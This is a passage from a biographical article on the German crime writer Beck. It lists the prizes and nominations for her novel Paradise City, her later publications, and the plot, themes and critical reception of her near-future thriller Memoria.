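Critics kept the novel on the Krimibestenliste from July to September 2020 and ranked it first in August. It won first place among the German-language books in the 2020 German Crime Fiction Prize. Beck also received the Krimifuchs, a Berlin crime prize, that year.

In 2021 the Heinrich Böll Stiftung Baden-Württemberg, the regional branch of a foundation close to the Green party, gave *Paradise City* its Political Crime Prize for the best socio-political crime novel in German. The 2025 prize also went to a novel dealing with algorithms, Marc-Uwe Kling's *Views*, a thriller about AI, social media and manipulation.

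*Paradise City* was also nominated for the 2021 Glauser Prize, a crime fiction award, in the best novel category. According to Suhrkamp's author page, it was also nominated that year for the Kurd Laßwitz Prize for best German-language science fiction novel. Beck had previously been nominated for the Kurd Laßwitz Prize as a translator.

### *Memoria* and later publications

Reclam published Beck's non-fiction book *Depression. 100 Seiten* in May 2021. That year she was also writer in residence in Tampere, Finland. Publishers in four countries, including Finland, had bought *Paradise City*.

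Her third near-future thriller, *Memoria*, followed in 2023. Its heroine, Harriet, has always believed that a seemingly harmless hand operation kept her from becoming a concert pianist. After she saves a woman from a forest fire during a hot summer, she begins to have memories that seem to belong to another life, including violent scenes in which she is the attacker. According to Suhrkamp's page on *Memoria*, she doubts her sanity and investigates her past, and each returning memory brings her closer to a dangerous truth.

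The publisher sums up the theme of *Memoria* as the question of who decides what people are allowed to forget. In *Paradise City* the authorities falsify the news, and Liina can check it by going to the Uckermark. Harriet has a harder task, because she can't rely on her own memory as evidence. A private plot also suits *Memoria* better than it suited *Paradise City*, because a novel about manipulated memory has to take place largely inside one person's life. Sartorius complained that *Paradise City* reduced a political system to one woman's relationships.

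Hanspeter Eggenberger, on the website krimikritik.com, called *Memoria* intelligent and enjoyable, and praised its crisp dialogue and its picture of the future. The novel has had less success abroad than *Paradise City*, and Suhrkamp lists only one rights sale, for the German audiobook.

In January 2026 *Memoria* was still the most recent new novel on Suhrkamp's author page. The only later entry was the 2024 reissue of *Brixton Hill*.
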